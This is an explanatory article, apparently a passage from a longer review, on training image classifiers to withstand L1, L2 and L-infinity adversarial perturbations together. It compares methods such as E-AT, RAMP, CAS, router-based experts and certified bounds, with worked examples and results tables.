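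E-AT is less robust than MAX on CIFAR-10 when the L2 radius is larger. When Jiang and Singh raised the radius from 0.5 to 1.5 and trained from scratch, E-AT kept 25.5% accuracy against L2 attacks and MAX kept 35.7%. Union accuracy was nearly the same, at 25.5% for E-AT and 35.6% for MAX. Anyone training a model should therefore compute the hull radius before leaving L2 out. For the usual ImageNet radii, 4/255 for L∞ and 255 for L1, the hull radius is almost exactly 2, which is the L2 radius used in the tests.

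### Choosing between the two remaining norms

E-AT runs a single attack per batch. When training from scratch, it works well enough to alternate between L1 and L-infinity or to toss a coin. A short fine-tuning run has less time to correct an imbalance, so E-AT chooses the norm on which the model is currently failing more often. It keeps a running average of the error rate under each attack, using only the batches on which it ran that attack, and draws norm p with probability

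$$\frac{\text{err}_p}{\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_\infty}.$$

A model trained only against L-infinity attacks might begin with error rates of 90% under L1 attacks and 45% under L-infinity. E-AT would then use L1 attacks for two thirds of the batches (0.90/1.35). If the error rates later reached 60% and 50%, the share of L1 batches would fall to 55%. E-AT restarts its averages of these error rates every epoch and needs no extra attacks to compute them.

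The rule improves union accuracy only slightly over choosing the norm by coin toss. After three epochs of fine-tuning a ResNet-18, union accuracy was 40.3% with the rule and 39.6% with a coin toss for an L1 specialist, 39.4% and 38.9% for an L2 specialist, and the same with both for an L-infinity specialist. The largest gain, from 45.1% to 46.4%, came when Croce and Hein trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch.

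### Three epochs instead of eighty

Fine-tuning saves far more time than dropping a norm. Croce and Hein took a model trained only against L-infinity attacks, with a union accuracy of 7.7%, and fine-tuned it for three epochs with each multi-norm method. The table compares the results with those of full training for 80 epochs. All the models are ResNet-18s tested at the usual radii with the same attacks. The times are calculated from the measured seconds per epoch on one GPU, and the accuracies are percentages.

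| Method | Union, 3 epochs from specialist | Time | Union, 80 epochs from scratch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 41.0 | 8 min | 40.4 | 3.6 h |
| E-AT | 42.2 | 8 min | 42.4 | 3.6 h |
| MSD | 42.6 | 15 min | 43.9 | 6.8 h |
| MAX | 42.2 | 23 min | 44.0 | 10.4 h |
| AVG | 40.6 | 24 min | 40.1 | 10.6 h |

Eight minutes of E-AT gives about the same robustness as 23 minutes of MAX, and comes within two points of ten hours of MAX. The slower methods are worth the extra compute only in a long run, and even then the gain is small. With 15 epochs of fine-tuning, which takes about 40 minutes, E-AT reached 43.2%.

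These times exclude training the specialist, which takes about 3.4 hours at the same rate. For someone without a robust model, training a specialist first saves almost no time, because E-AT from scratch takes about as long. Starting from a specialist does save time when someone else has already published one, as is often the case for large networks.

The starting model has to be robust to some type of perturbation, but which type matters less. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ordinary, non-robust ResNet-18 for three epochs, its union accuracy reached only 29.8%, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. After 15 epochs, the figures were 40.0% and 76.0%. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been trained against changes limited by a model of human perception instead of a norm, and its union accuracy rose from 27.7% to 42.3%. With the same procedure, a ResNet-50 first trained for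 L-infinity robustness reached 43.4%, and one first trained for L2 robustness reached 41.7%.

For the largest networks, Croce and Hein used only E-AT. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one epoch on ImageNet. The WideResNets had extra training data.

| Network and original norm | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, L-infinity | 65.6 → 54.3 | 66.9 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
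| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, L2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, L-infinity | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L-infinity | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L2 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

The two WideResNets began with very different strengths but ended within three points of each other in every column, with the first losing 11.3 points against L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, L1 was the harder norm. Of the two ResNet-50s, the one trained for L2 robustness was the better starting point, and it already had some L1 robustness.

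Even a three-epoch run on the WideResNet-70-16 takes over eight hours with the extra data, because each epoch takes more than 10,000 seconds. On ImageNet, an E-AT epoch takes about 13.5 hours, roughly halfway between an L-infinity epoch (6 hours) and an L1 epoch (20 hours). The L1 epoch takes longer because the L1 attack needs 15 steps, while the L-infinity attack needs five.

### What fine-tuning erases

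The 11.3-point loss would have been much larger if the fine-tuning had used only L1 attacks. Croce and Hein also retrained the two WideResNet-70-16 specialists for three epochs against a single new norm, with these results in percent.

| Specialist and fine-tuning | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity specialist, unchanged | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| Fine-tuned on L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
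| Fine-tuned on L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| L2 specialist, unchanged | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| Fine-tuned on L-infinity | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |

Three epochs of adversarial training on L1 produced the most L1-robust CIFAR-10 model then known. It scored nearly ten points above the previous best, although the earlier model was a smaller network trained without extra data. The same three epochs also cut the model's L-infinity accuracy by almost half. Training the L2-robust model on L-infinity reduced its L1 accuracy by two thirds.

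Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, give a simple account of such losses. Consider a model that has trained on one attack and now trains on another, and let D be the distance that its weights move in the second phase. For small moves, the change in the average risk over the two attacks is at most about

$$-\,g\,D\cos\psi + \tfrac12\,\lambda\,D^2.$$

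Here g is the length of the gradient of the average risk, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the new attack's risk, and λ is the steepest curvature of the average risk. The first term is the progress from moving in a partly helpful direction, and the second is the damage from overshooting. Progress is guaranteed only while D stays below 2g cos ψ/λ. With g = 1 and λ = 10, this limit is 0.1 at an angle of 60 degrees, but only about 0.02 at 84 degrees, where the gradients are nearly perpendicular. Training on one attack for a long time can easily exceed the limit, whereas E-AT and SAT keep switching attacks, which tends to correct the drift before it grows large. The bound is conservative, and Wang and colleagues recommend using estimates of it only as guidance.

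### Holding on to the first norm

Switching between attacks during fine-tuning reduces the loss of robustness to the original norm but doesn't prevent it. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a model on CIFAR-10 that had already been trained against L-infinity attacks. Within one epoch, it lost substantial L-infinity robustness on the training images, both with L1 attacks alone and with E-AT, which switches between attacks. Their method, RAMP, adds a penalty meant to preserve that robustness.

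RAMP first chooses two norms to train on. According to an earlier version of Jiang and Singh's paper, it takes three models, each trained against one norm, measures each model's accuracy under attacks in that norm, and picks the two norms with the lowest accuracy. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, these are L-infinity and L1, the pair E-AT also uses. If the L2 radius is 1.5, they are L2 and L-infinity, so RAMP can adapt to radii at which E-AT's geometric argument fails.

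RAMP then trains on the worse of the two attacks for each image. Its added penalty, called logit pairing, applies only to images that the model still classifies correctly under the norm it first trained on, here L-infinity. If the model assigns class j a probability of p_j under the L-infinity attack and r_j under the L1 attack, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{r_j},$$

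averaged over the selected images and multiplied by a weight λ (unrelated to the curvature above).

For example, a model might assign a frog picture probabilities of 0.7 for frog, 0.2 for deer and 0.1 for bird under the L-infinity attack, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 under the L1 attack. The penalty applies because the model classifies the L-infinity version correctly, and its value is 0.34. The ordinary loss on the L1 version is −log 0.3, or 1.20. With λ at 0.5, the value used for fine-tuning, the total loss for this image is 1.37. If the model had also failed under the L-infinity attack, RAMP would have used only the ordinary loss, because there would have been no correct prediction to copy.

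After one epoch on the training images, RAMP kept 14% more union robustness than E-AT and 28% more than fine-tuning on L1. However, a larger λ lowers clean accuracy.

RAMP's other component, gradient projection, brings in ordinary training on clean images. Starting from the same weights, it trains one copy of the model for an epoch on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares the two weight changes layer by layer. If the cosine c between a layer's two changes is positive, meaning they point in broadly the same direction, RAMP multiplies the clean change by c. Otherwise it sets the clean change to zero. It then updates the layer by the average of the adversarial change and the scaled clean change. With a cosine of 0.2, for instance, a layer moves by half the adversarial change plus a tenth of the clean one.

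Gradient projection mixes in the clean change because the adversarial one is computed from a finite set of images and is therefore noisy. The clean change points in a somewhat wrong direction but can reduce the noise. In Jiang and Singh's approximate analysis, mixing helps if the squared noise is more than about a third of the squared difference between the clean and adversarial gradients, after that difference is scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the angle between them. They argue that this factor is tiny in practice. Applied on its own to L-infinity training of a ResNet-18, gradient projection raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

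RAMP's extra clean epoch and projection add little training time. On a ResNet-18, the clean epoch took 6 seconds and the projection 0.04 seconds, compared with 78 seconds for an epoch of standard adversarial training on the same GPU. Running a second attack on every image takes much longer. According to Jiang and Singh, RAMP as a whole requires more computation than E-AT and less than MAX.

### How much RAMP gains

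Jiang and Singh fine-tuned seven models trained only for L-infinity robustness, using RAMP and E-AT, then tested the resulting models on all test images with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Croce and Hein had already applied E-AT to the same seven models, and the last column gives their original results. The figures are union accuracies in percent.

| Data and network | RAMP | E-AT, rerun | E-AT, original |
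|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 46.9 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | 52.7 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 52.9 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20.9 | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 29.1 | 23.4 | 26.7 |

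RAMP beats the rerun of E-AT on every model, by three points on average. Against E-AT's original figures, the average lead shrinks to about 1.6 points, and RAMP falls slightly behind on both ResNet-50s. The original CIFAR-10 tests used only 1,000 images and two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so they may slightly overstate E-AT's robustness. But different tests probably don't explain the whole gap between the original and rerun results on ImageNet. The rerun XCiT-S did better than the original against L-infinity attacks (38.1% against 36.4%) and worse against L1 attacks (23.8% against 28.4%). A stronger attack can't raise a model's accuracy, so the rerun probably balanced the norms differently. RAMP's lead on XCiT-S is likely closer to two points than to six.

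RAMP has a smaller advantage over MAX, though Jiang and Singh compared the two methods' union accuracy over the three norms only on a ResNet-18. When fine-tuned with an L-infinity radius of 2/255, RAMP reached 60.1% and MAX 60.0%. With an L2 radius of 1.5, they reached 36.9% and 36.6%. RAMP's lead was larger when the models were trained from scratch, with 59.1% against 56.4% at the small L-infinity radius and 37.1% against 35.6% at the large L2 radius. At the usual radii, RAMP with a λ of 2 matched MAX's union accuracy of 44.0%, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. On this evidence, RAMP mainly achieves MAX's union accuracy with less computation, and does slightly better in some settings.

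### Fewer steps and added noise

E-AT and RAMP still use ten steps per attack on CIFAR-10. A single-step attack would reduce the gradient computations per update from eleven to two, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand the single large step but not a multi-step attack. L1 training is especially prone to this.

Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of Lp Threat Models*, avoided the collapse by changing the training loss. They reported worst-case accuracy over the three norms similar to or better than that of multi-step methods. They also reported the first L1-robust model trained using only single-step attacks. Their method trains from scratch, so it doesn't need a model already trained for one norm.

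Shaped Noise Augmented Processing (SNAP), which Patil, Tuttle and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a network only against L-infinity attacks. It puts an extra layer before the network that adds random noise to the image, and it learns the noise's distribution along with the network's weights. Adversarial training tends to flatten the decision boundary, which SNAP relies on so that the noise can also protect against L1 and L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SNAP raised the union accuracy of four L-infinity training methods by 14 to 20 points. Those methods started with very low union accuracy, as is usual when training only against L-infinity attacks, so the size of the gain doesn't show how SNAP would compare with E-AT. The noise also makes robustness harder to test, because the gradient from a single draw of noise is misleading and an attacker has to average over many draws.

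### Choosing among 21 attacks

With three norms, running every attack takes about three times as much computation as running one. Wang and colleagues train against 21 attacks, so running them all takes about twenty times as much. These include attacks in the three norms, 17 image changes such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, and one attack based on a model of human perception. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), runs one attack per batch and treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, dividing its tries between those that have given high rewards so far and those it has rarely tried.

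CAS bases an attack's reward on how quickly the loss under that attack has been falling over its most recent uses and on its apparent effect on the other attacks. Suppose the loss under blur fell from 1.2 to 1.0 between the last two batches that used blur, and that L1 accounted for 40% of the batches in that interval. CAS credits L1 with 40% of log(1.2/1.0), or 0.07. If the loss had risen, L1 would have received a penalty. The credit is only a guess at cause and effect, because CAS assigns it according to how often it used each attack, without measuring what each attack did.

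CAS then gives attack v the score

$$e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}},$$

where R_v is the total reward, N the number of batches so far, N_v the number that used attack v, and α a setting that Wang and colleagues put at 10. The second term favours neglected attacks. After 1,000 batches, it is 1.18 for an attack used ten times and 0.37 for one used a hundred times. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score multiplied by a weight that the user sets for its importance.

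The table shows the results of fine-tuning an L-infinity specialist for ten epochs on CIFAR-10. PCGrad computes a gradient for each attack and removes the parts that conflict. Accuracies are percentages, and the weighted mean gives the three norms combined the same weight as the 18 other attacks combined. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Method | Three norms | Other attacks | Weighted mean | Time (s) |
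|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 53.8 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 52.9 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 2,391 |
| CAS | 52.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 2,408 |
| AVG | 53.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 53.8 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 47,824 |

CAS gains 0.4 points on random choice, which is about the spread between runs, and it does worse on the three norms. The evidence for CAS is stronger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where it averaged 57.8%, compared with 55.9% for SAT and 57.6% for PCGrad. On that dataset, CAS gave more weight to snow, blur and fog. Removing the part of the reward that credits effects on other attacks lowered the average to 55.8%, so that part seems to account for the gain. These results give a defender concerned only with the three norms no reason to prefer CAS to SAT.

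### The best union accuracy so far

CAS can't be ranked against E-AT or RAMP on union accuracy, because Wang and colleagues report only averages. The same problem affects *Generalist++* (2025), which uses AVG, MSD, E-AT and RAMP as baselines but defines "union" as the mean of L-infinity and L2 accuracy. A model could score well on that measure and fail every L1 attack. *S2O* reports small improvements over RAMP, but for other radii.

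As of October 2026, RAMP appears to have the highest published union accuracies at the usual radii, with 53.3% on CIFAR-10 using WideResNet-70-16 and 29.1% on ImageNet using XCiT-S.

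## Can a model specialise by perturbation type?

MAX, E-AT and RAMP all train one set of weights to resist every attack. The alternative is to keep a specialist for each perturbation type and add a router, which is a classifier that predicts each image's perturbation type and sends the image to the matching specialist.

Based on Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 results, a perfect router would match each specialist on its own norm, giving an average accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 53.4% for MAX. Union accuracy could rise by at most about four points, to the weakest specialist's accuracy on its own norm.

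A bad router could lose much more than that. The L-infinity specialist has only 6.3% accuracy under L1 attacks, so if the router sent it more than about a fifth of the L1-attacked images, the system would do worse against L1 than MAX. The limit for sending L-infinity-attacked images to the L1 specialist is about a tenth, because MAX's accuracy under L-infinity attacks is already close to the L-infinity specialist's.

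An attacker can try to cause such mistakes deliberately, since the router is usually a neural network too. *Adversarial detectors*, which only have to tell altered images from unaltered ones, met this problem early. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trained a small network on a classifier's internal features to do this, and it also recognised attacks that were similar to those in its training or weaker. The paper then introduced an adversary designed with the detector in mind and trained the detector against it. Later attacks nevertheless fooled detectors of this kind, even ones paired with adversarially trained classifiers. For a system with a router g, such an attack looks for a change δ that maximizes

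$$L_{\text{class}}(f(x+\delta),\,y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{route}}(g(x+\delta)),$$

where the first term rewards a wrong label, the second rewards a wrong route, and λ sets the balance. An attack that uses only the first term, and follows gradients only through the chosen specialist, leaves the router largely untested.

Routing is also subject to Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility theorem, because a router and its specialists together are one classifier. Routing can help only on data where different perturbation types leave different traces.

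### PROTECTOR: a router and separate specialists

Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, built PROTECTOR, a two-stage system. The first stage predicts the perturbation type, and the second uses a classifier adversarially trained against that type. They prove on a toy task that adversarial examples of different types follow different distributions, and support this with experiments on Lp attacks and common corruptions.

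The linear case shows why the types might be separable. An L-infinity attack on a linear classifier changes every value by the full radius, while an L1 attack changes only the value with the largest weight, also by the full radius. In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) calculated the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions, which measures how far one must move to become the other. If both attacks have radius ε and the image has d values, the distance is ε√(d − 1), or about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image. However, any two different distributions have a distance above zero, so this result doesn't show that a router could identify the type from a single image.

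Some experimental evidence suggests that a model could specialise by perturbation type. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) used one network to extract the perturbation from an image and another to identify whether PGD, C&W or DeepFool had produced it. The three attacks left visibly different textures, and the classification also worked on attacks made against other models. But these are different attack algorithms rather than different norms, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid identification.

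An attacker can also choose a change that belongs to two types at once. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.009 stays within both the L2 and the L-infinity limits, so there is no single correct type for the router to choose. Overlap between the specialists helps with such changes. For example, the L-infinity specialist also withstands most L2 attacks.

The theoretical case for PROTECTOR is that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the router and fooling the classifier behind it. Maini and colleagues prove a trade-off of this kind. For example, an L1 attacker might want the router to send an image to the L-infinity specialist, which is weak against L1 attacks. The perturbation then has to look like L-infinity noise, which covers the whole image. An L1 budget of 12 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each value by only about 1/255, an eighth of what that specialist was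 trained to withstand. Concentrating the budget on a few values does more damage, but the perturbation then looks like an L1 attack, and the router sends the image to the L1 specialist.

The trade-off is weaker if the router is easy to fool. A neural network router may respond to patterns much fainter than real L-infinity noise, and the attacker could then use a small part of the perturbation budget to fool the router and the rest to fool the specialist.

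On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier adversarial training methods by more than 5% against the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. It also showed large gains on a wider set of attacks that included spatial changes and recolouring. The 5% figure doesn't separate attacks optimised against both stages from attacks on the specialists alone, so it doesn't show how well the router resists an attacker who knows the whole system.

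### Separate normalisation for each type

PROTECTOR needs a complete network for every perturbation type. Liu and colleagues' gated batch normalisation (GBN) shares nearly all of the network between types and separates only the normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel of the network's internal signal and divides by a standard deviation. It uses the current batch's statistics during training and running averages at test time.

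GBN keeps four sets of these averages in each layer, one for clean images and one for each of the three norms. All four share the same convolutional weights. The weights are meant to hold information about objects, while the statistics absorb the differences between perturbation types. In a network trained with separate branches, the running means and variances differed between types, though hardly at all in the first layer.

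During training, the perturbation type of every image is known, so each batch passes through the branch for its type. A small gate network in each layer learns to predict the type from the layer's input. At test time, the gate gives each branch a weight, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the four normalised signals. Suppose a channel has the value 5. The clean branch, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, normalises it to 1.5, and the L-infinity branch, with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, normalises it to 0.5. If the gate puts 25% on the clean branch and 75% on the L-infinity branch, the output is 0.75. Using only the highest-weighted branch gave almost the same accuracy.

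The table shows results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The radii are the usual ones, except that the L-infinity radius is 0.03.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBN | 80.7 | 49.9 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 48.7 |
| MSD | 79.1 | 38.0 | 58.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 |
| L-infinity specialist | 84.2 | 42.1 | 50.3 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| L2 specialist | 87.9 | 19.3 | 51.0 | 34.2 | 19.0 |
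| L1 specialist | 84.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 22.3 | 0.0 |

GBN's lead was even larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where its union accuracy was 38.9% and MSD's was 5.0%. Four branches also did much better than two. An earlier design had one branch for clean images and one for adversarial images, and someone had to choose the right branch by hand. When Liu and colleagues added a gate to it, its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 20.7%.

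These results are hard to take at face value. GBN beats every specialist on the specialist's own norm, by nearly eight points for L-infinity and by 35 for L1. This is partly because the specialists were weak. Croce and Hein's L1 specialist reached 59.5%, though on a larger network. But GBN, using a ResNet-20, also has slightly higher L-infinity accuracy than their L-infinity specialist, which uses a far larger ResNet-18.

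Gradient masking would explain the rest. GBN kept 56.0% accuracy under a single-step L-infinity attack, 72.9% under a ten-step version with momentum and 58.1% under PGD with 1,000 steps. More steps should make an attack stronger, as they did for the MSD model, whose accuracy under the same attacks was 46.4%, 45.3% and 42.6%. The four attacks in AutoAttack also succeeded on partly different images. The most successful one left GBN with 58.9% accuracy, but together they reduced it to 50.9%, so further attacks might well reduce it more. Liu and colleagues deny that GBN depends on masked gradients and cite their tests with gradient-free attacks.

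They attacked the gates in two ways. In one experiment, they created ordinary adversarial examples and then altered them again to make the gates mispredict the perturbation type. The first gate's accuracy on L1 examples fell from 85.2% to 48.2%, but the network still classified 71% to 73% of the images correctly. Under plain PGD it classified fewer correctly, between 58.5% and 69.5% depending on the norm, so the second alteration had evidently undone some of the damage from the first. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform against an attack that tries to fool the gates and the classifier together.

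In the other experiment, the attacker fixed one branch by hand and computed the perturbation through it. The worst choice of branch lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Neither experiment combined the gates and the classifier in a single loss. Because GBN's gates are soft, an ordinary attack can in principle backpropagate through them, but with 19 gates in a ResNet-20, the resulting gradients may not help it find strong perturbations.

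GBN is also less robust to a norm that has no branch of its own. A version trained only on L1 and L-infinity kept 41.8% accuracy against L2 PGD, compared with 69.5% for the full model and 59.2% for AVG. E-AT trains on the same two norms but loses almost no robustness to L2 on CIFAR-10. The gates also make GBN slower. It took 2.0 seconds to classify 10,000 images, about three times as long as MSD, and each training epoch took about four times as long.

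### Drawing experts from a curve of weights

A mixture of experts is a network in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts, with a router that sends each input to one or a few of them. Earlier work on making these networks robust mostly considered a single perturbation type. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used experts for different norms and obtained them with less computation than training each one separately.

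They start with two specialists, one trained against L1 attacks and one against L-infinity attacks. They then look for a path between the two networks' weights along which every intermediate network also works. Such paths often exist between independently trained networks, a property known as mode connectivity. With θ₁ and θ₂ as the weights of the two specialists, the path is

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

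Halfway along the path, each weight is the sum of a quarter of its value in θ₁, half of its value in ω and a quarter of its value in θ₂. Training changes only ω, which bends the path, and leaves the specialists fixed. For each batch, the procedure picks a random point t on the path, attacks the network at that point with MSD and updates ω to lower the loss.

To save time, Zhang and Wang update only the 30% of values in ω that have the largest squared gradients at the start. This cut the curve's training time by 36% and lowered average accuracy along the curve by less than one point under every attack. They also prove that the resulting increase in training loss is at most proportional to the squared distance that the frozen values would have moved in full training. That distance is unknown in advance, so they use the initial gradient as a stand-in.

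Networks near each end of the finished curve are the most accurate against that end's norm, and L2 accuracy peaks at two points in between. Zhang and Wang sample networks along the curve and score each by its lowest accuracy across the three norms. Among those within two percentage points of the best score, they pick the most accurate network for clean images and for each norm.

Only the three layers whose gradients respond most strongly to the attacks become mixtures, with one expert from each of the four networks. The remaining layers come from the shortlisted network whose weights are closest to those of the chosen four, and they stay frozen.

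Each mixture layer has its own router, which sends the image to the expert with the highest score. An image may go to the L1 expert in one layer and the clean expert in the next, so there are 4³, or 64, possible routes. The routers and experts then train together on a loss that gives 40% weight to clean images and 60% to MSD attacks. Unlike GBN's gates, the routers never train on labels for the perturbation type. The experts may drift from their original specialities, since they all keep training on attacks in every norm.

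Zhang and Wang compared the result with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier defence based on mode connectivity. For CIFAR-100, they used a WideResNet-28-10 and the usual CIFAR-10 radii. For ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they used a small vision transformer and radii of 4/255 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1. They ran AutoAttack separately for each norm and counted an image towards union accuracy only if the model classified it correctly under all three attacks. The figures are percentages.

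| Data and method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.7 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 17.4 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.7 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 24.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.3 | 19.7 | 36.5 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.2 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.9 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 62.1 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.6 | 42.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 39.7 |

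Robust CurveMoE leads in every column, and using five mixture layers instead of three raised its union accuracy further, to 19.5% and 42.9%. It has more parameters than a single network, and its training is long. On CIFAR-100, each specialist trains for 150 epochs, the curve for 50 and the mixture for 50. The comparison leaves out MAX, E-AT and RAMP.

AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of a network like this one. When a router picks one expert outright, gradients carry little information about how an attack could change the route. One of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients, but it isn't designed to search for weak routes either.

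Zhang and Wang also attacked the routers and an expert together. Their attack stays within the L-infinity limit and uses a loss like the one at the start of this section, with λ set to 0.8. It steers the image towards the L1 expert while making that expert misclassify it. They ran it on three versions of the network that differ in how far a candidate expert's worst-norm accuracy may fall below the best on the curve. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

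| Data | Allowed shortfall (points) | L-infinity AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 21.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 22.3 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 | 42.9 | 31.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 | 47.5 | 15.7 |

Allowing more specialised experts improved the AutoAttack score but made the network much easier to break. On ImageNet-100, the version that scored best under AutoAttack lost two thirds of its L-infinity accuracy under the joint attack. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend the strictest limit, two points, which they used for their main results.

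Even with that limit, the joint attack changes the comparison. The 18.2% union accuracy on CIFAR-100 doesn't include this attack. If the 14.6% is the whole network's accuracy under the joint attack, as it appears to be, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, below the scores of both MSD and ERMC. On ImageNet-100 the corresponding ceiling is 38.2%, which is less than a percentage point above ERMC's score, a difference within the spread between runs.

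The joint attack covers only one combination of norm and expert. An L1 attack that steers images towards the L-infinity expert would be a natural next test.

### Adjusting the balance after training

*A Tunable Framework for Joint Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Multi-Norm Robustness* (2025) lets the operator choose a model's speciality after a single training run. It adds two noise-injection modules to the network, one to adjust the convolutional layers and one to adjust the batch normalisation layers. The operator can then shift the network's emphasis between clean images, sparse perturbations such as L1 attacks and dense ones such as L-infinity attacks. The modules do not slow classification. The paper reports results comparable to or better than those of existing methods.

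This network has no gate to attack, because the setting doesn't depend on the image. That removes the weakness that the joint attack exploited in Robust CurveMoE, but the network also can't adapt to the attack it faces. An attacker who knows or guesses the setting can use the type of perturbation that it protects against least. The adjustment is useful to an operator who has good reason to expect one type, or to a researcher who wants to measure the trade-off without training many networks. If the attacker can choose any type, the network should be judged by its union accuracy at a single fixed setting.

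## Can robustness to several norms be proved?

Accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness, because a better attack may fool the model on images where earlier attacks failed, as happened when Croce and Hein retested the original MSD model. A certificate is a proof that no change in the allowed set alters the model's prediction on a given image, and a verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, so no later attack can lower it.

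*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy at equal radii. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, so an image without one may still be robust. For a union of norms, an image counts as certified only if the verifier finds a proof for every ball.

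### Bounds for a small ReLU layer

Interval bound propagation looks for a proof by working out the range of every number inside the network as the image varies over the allowed set. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

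The network's score is s = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and its answer is correct as long as s is positive. On the unaltered input, s is 0.3.

An L-infinity attacker with radius 0.05 can change each input by up to 0.05, so x₁ − x₂ can change by up to 0.1 and stays between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₂ stays between 0 and 0.1. The score is lowest when h₁ is smallest and h₂ is largest, which gives 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1. This is positive, so the answer is certified.

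| Allowed change | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, radius 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L1, radius 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.14 |
| L-infinity, radius 0.1 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.20 | −0.10 |

Only the first step depends on the norm. For instance, an L1 attacker with radius 0.08 can change each of the two sums by at most 0.08. The top two rows together certify robustness over the union of those two balls, neither of which contains the other.

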